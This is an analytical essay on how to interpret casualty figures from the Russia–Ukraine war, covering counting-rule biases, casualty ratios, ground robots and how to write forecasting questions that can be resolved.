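If a source always overstates losses by the same factor, the percentage change from month to month is still correct. The General Staff's estimate rose 25%, from 54,400 in October to 68,104 in November. If both figures were 1.9 times too high, the true ones would be 28,600 and 35,800, and the rise would still be 25%. But the increase in men would be 7,200 instead of 13,700, and calculating when Russia will run out of soldiers requires the number of men.

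A change in the counting rules does not cancel out when figures from two years are compared. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that obituaries of Russian soldiers rose from 135 a day in 2024 to 220 in 2025. Applying the ratio of deaths to obituaries from the summer of 2025, it estimated 240 and 390 deaths a day, a rise of about 63% in both series, but warned that the real rise was probably slower. Meduza's *Western analysts say Russia is on track to losing 50,000 soldiers* (2026) gave two reasons. Court cases declaring missing soldiers dead, about 90,000 by late 2025, added men who vanished in earlier years to the records as new deaths, and volunteers had become better at finding obituaries.

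Slower registration of deaths pushed a different series the other way. Silent Crow's *Russia's combat losses in the data of Rosstat*, the hackers' own page on the leak, reports that Russian offices had registered 46% of early-2024 deaths within 30 days, but only 21% of late-2025 deaths. If 10,000 soldiers had died in a month of each period, counts taken after 30 days would be 4,600 and then 2,100, and deaths would seem to have more than halved. If deaths had really doubled to 20,000, the second count would be 4,200, which is still 9% lower than the first.

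A trend deserves more weight than a level when the same office has counted the same thing under the same rules, ideally in the same season. The Ukrainian video count did not meet these conditions in late 2025, because the government doubled the reward for hitting infantry just before the count nearly doubled. A level deserves more weight after an outside check, such as a comparison with the leaked Russian records, which are good evidence of how many have died but weaker evidence for the most recent months.

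Comparing two series with different counting rules can also help show whether a change is real. The Unmanned Systems Forces reported more than 20,000 Russians hit in November, at least 19% more than in October, while the General Staff's total rose by 25%. Both are part of the same armed forces and may share some records. But their counting rules are unlikely to have changed in the same direction in the same month, so the November rise is probably real. It could have come from more Russian attacks, more Ukrainian missions or better drones.

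### From 4:1 to 6:1

Several of these steps were missing from a 2026 discussion in an online forecasting community. One commenter put the ratio of Russian to Ukrainian casualties at about 4:1 and said Ukraine had an official policy of replacing 30% of its infantry with ground robots by the end of 2026. The commenter reasoned that if this removed 30% of Ukrainian casualties, the ratio would become 6:1, and Ukraine could then fight more or less indefinitely.

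The arithmetic is nearly right. Cutting the Ukrainian side by 30% raises the ratio from 4:1 to about 5.7:1. Reaching 6:1 would take a cut of one third.

The starting ratio of 4:1 drew the most criticism. When another participant doubted it, the commenter called it an educated guess, based on attackers typically losing two or three men for each defender. That range may come from confusion with a well-known military rule of thumb. *Drones and the changing character of war*, an article from the US Army War College, traces the "3:1" rule to equations that Frederick Lanchester wrote in the First World War to show why commanders should mass their forces. The rule concerns how many soldiers an attacker should bring. Under Lanchester's equations for aimed fire, an attacking force three times the size of an equally good defending force would win while losing about one man for every six defenders.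 Real defenders have trenches and mines, so the equations don't predict actual losses, but the rule can't support a casualty ratio of 3:1.

Despite that weak argument, 4:1 is a reasonable number. The evidence supports a ratio of about 2.5 to 6 for deaths over the whole war, and CSIS's totals for early 2026 are consistent with any casualty ratio of 3.6 or higher. The commenter also fairly replied that robots would matter just as much if the ratio went from 2:1 to 3:1. A 30% cut multiplies any ratio by 1.43, so the proportional improvement is the same whatever the starting ratio.

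The weak part of the commenter's forecast is the 30% figure, which resembles a claim by Andrii Biletskyi, commander of Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps. In Armed Forces Press' *Ground robots could replace one third of Ukrainian troops on front line* (2026), he says that ground robots could replace up to a third of the infantry on the line of contact. Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* reports that he limited the claim to units that actively use robots, which could need up to 30% fewer front-line infantry. The commenter used one commander's upper limit for those units as the expected result for the whole army.

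Others have suggested similar shares. In 2020 General Sir Nick Carter, then head of Britain's armed forces, told Sky News that an army of 120,000 in the 2030s might include 30,000 robots. In 2024 Mark Milley, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, guessed that a quarter to a third of the American military could be robotic within 10 to 15 years. None of these men published a calculation, so their agreement adds little support to Biletskyi's claim.

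Replacing 30% of infantry would not necessarily prevent 30% of casualties, either. The reduction is roughly

infantry's share of casualties × share of infantry replaced × relative danger of the jobs replaced

If infantry suffer 70% of Ukrainian casualties and the robots take over jobs of average danger, casualties fall by 0.7 × 0.3 × 1, or 21%, and the ratio rises to 5.1:1. If the jobs are one and a half times as dangerous as average, casualties fall by about 32%, and the commenter's 6:1 is nearly right. If Ukraine gets only halfway to its target and the jobs are of average danger, casualties fall by 10.5%.

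| Starting ratio | Casualties fall 10.5% | Casualties fall 21% | Casualties fall 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5:1 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| 4:1 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| 8:1 | 8.9 | 10.1 | 11.4 |

The current use of robots supports both sides of the argument. They mostly carry supplies, which is dangerous work because drones attack anything that moves on the roads. The Lowy Institute reports that one brigade moved more than 200 tonnes by robot in a month, or 10,000 loads of 20 kilograms, and that robots handle 70% of its front-line logistics. These runs can save lives without replacing any soldiers in the trenches. But the scale is still modest. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, spoke of more than 7,000 ground-robot missions in a month, or roughly 230 a day along the whole front.

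The calculation also assumes Russian casualties stay the same. Defending infantry kill some of the attackers, so with fewer infantry Russia might lose fewer men. If Russian casualties fell by 5%, the 5.7 would become 5.4. Commanders might also send the spared soldiers to attack elsewhere, where some would become casualties.

There is some evidence that Ukrainian losses have fallen. In UNITED24 Media's *Russia Will Lose the War, Ukraine’s Top General Says*, commander-in-chief Mykhailo Drapatyi claims a 25% cut in 2026. He has a strong incentive to report a cut, and the figure would include the effects of changes other than AI. An analyst quoted in RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine* attributed part of Ukraine's improvement to drones, but much more of it to better cooperation between drones, infantry and artillery. If the commenter's 4:1 describes 2026, it already includes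 most of that 25%, so subtracting the 25% again would count most of it twice.

Even a 6:1 casualty ratio would not mean that Ukraine could fight indefinitely. If Russia's casualties stay at October's 54,400 a month, Ukraine would have 13,600 casualties a month at 4:1 and about 9,100 at 6:1. Whether it could sustain either number depends on how many soldiers it recruits and how many desert, which the ratio does not measure. The commenter had mentioned desertion as a serious problem. The absolute number of casualties matters here because it affects how many soldiers Ukraine has to replace.

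### Two ways to be wrong

Forecasters risk believing inflated figures. One who took the first year's claims of Russian deaths literally would have expected the Russian army to collapse long ago.

The opposite error gets less attention, but some of the most careful researchers on Russian losses have made it. In February 2026, Meduza argued that the apparent surge in deaths in 2025 was largely an artefact of late paperwork. It put deaths at no more than about 600 a day and irrecoverable losses at about 27,000 a month. The paperwork problem was real, and Meduza did good work in finding it. But according to Shukiurov, the leaked records contain more than 19,000 deaths for May 2025 alone, or about 613 a day, not counting unregistered deaths.

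The later totals are further evidence of a surge in deaths. Meduza and Mediazona had estimated 75,000 deaths after two years of war. If 700,000 had died by late September 2026, an average of about 660 people died each day in between. Even if the true toll after two years was 120,000, the average was about 610. Unless the new total is too high, deaths must have exceeded 600 a day for much of that time. Meduza had correctly shown that the evidence for a surge was bad, but deaths had in fact surged.

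Something similar could happen with AI. The June 2025 finding that neither army was using AI drones at scale was sound, but it was out of date within about a year. Most published figures for AI's effect on hit rates are unreliable, but drones could still be improving quickly.

It is better to give a poor figure a small weight than none, and to keep both explanations in the forecast. Suppose a forecaster in February 2026 had given a 60% chance to Meduza's reading, at 600 deaths a day, and a 40% chance to a real surge, at 900. The weighted average is 720 deaths a day. More usefully, the forecaster would have had a reason to look for the record that could show which explanation was right, and would have known which way to adjust the estimate when it appeared.

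### Writing questions that resolve

A forecast is easier to score and learn from if its question names one published series. The question "Will Russia lose more than 50,000 soldiers in a month?" doesn't name one, so its answer depends on what counts as a loss. The General Staff counted 54,400 losses in October 2026, which makes the answer yes. But Meduza reports that Zelenskyy's target was 50,000 killed. If 46% of casualties die, October's losses included about 25,000 deaths, which makes the answer no. The Unmanned Systems Forces use a third measure, Russians hit, and counted just over 20,000 in November.

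A forecast question can name its data series and still be ambiguous. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's daily page is a good candidate for such a question because it appears every day in the same format. Its *Total russian combat losses in Ukraine as of November 25, 2026* (2026) gives approximately 1,643,580 personnel, an increase of 2,091. It describes the increase as the losses of 24 November, but the total as running to 25 November inclusive. That one-day difference could change a monthly total by more than 2,000 losses, or about 3%. The ministry also says that the data are being updated, so a question has to specify whether later corrections count.

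A data series can also end, as when Rosstat stopped publishing its mortality data in mid-2025, as Mediazona notes. Any forecasting question that relied on the data could not have been resolved. An office with a public target also has a stake in reaching it. If the ministry that publishes the figures has made 50,000 its goal, a threshold of 45,000 or 60,000 is safer than one of exactly 50,000.

A question that deals with these problems might read as follows:

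*Take the total for Russian personnel on the Ukrainian Defence Ministry's page dated 1 November 2027, and subtract the total on its page dated 1 October 2027. Will the difference exceed 60,000? Use the totals as first published. If a page is missing, use the General Staff's own post for that day. If the General Staff announces a new definition of losses in between, cancel the question.*

This question tracks a published estimate, which may differ from the true losses, and it has little to do with AI. A question closer to AI's effect is whether the Unmanned Systems Forces will report at least 15 casualties per 100 strike missions in October 2027, up from about 11 a year earlier. Comparing the same month in both years avoids seasonal effects, and dividing by missions removes the effect of flying more of them. Easier targets or a looser definition of a hit could still raise the rate.

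Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who sells guidance modules, forecast that most front-line drones would have them by about June 2026. Nobody can score that forecast, because no public data series measures AI guidance itself. Forecasters can ask instead whether, by the end of 2027, the ministry will publish a monthly count of kills by guided drones. That question can be settled either way, and if the ministry does publish the count, forecasters could ask better questions about AI.
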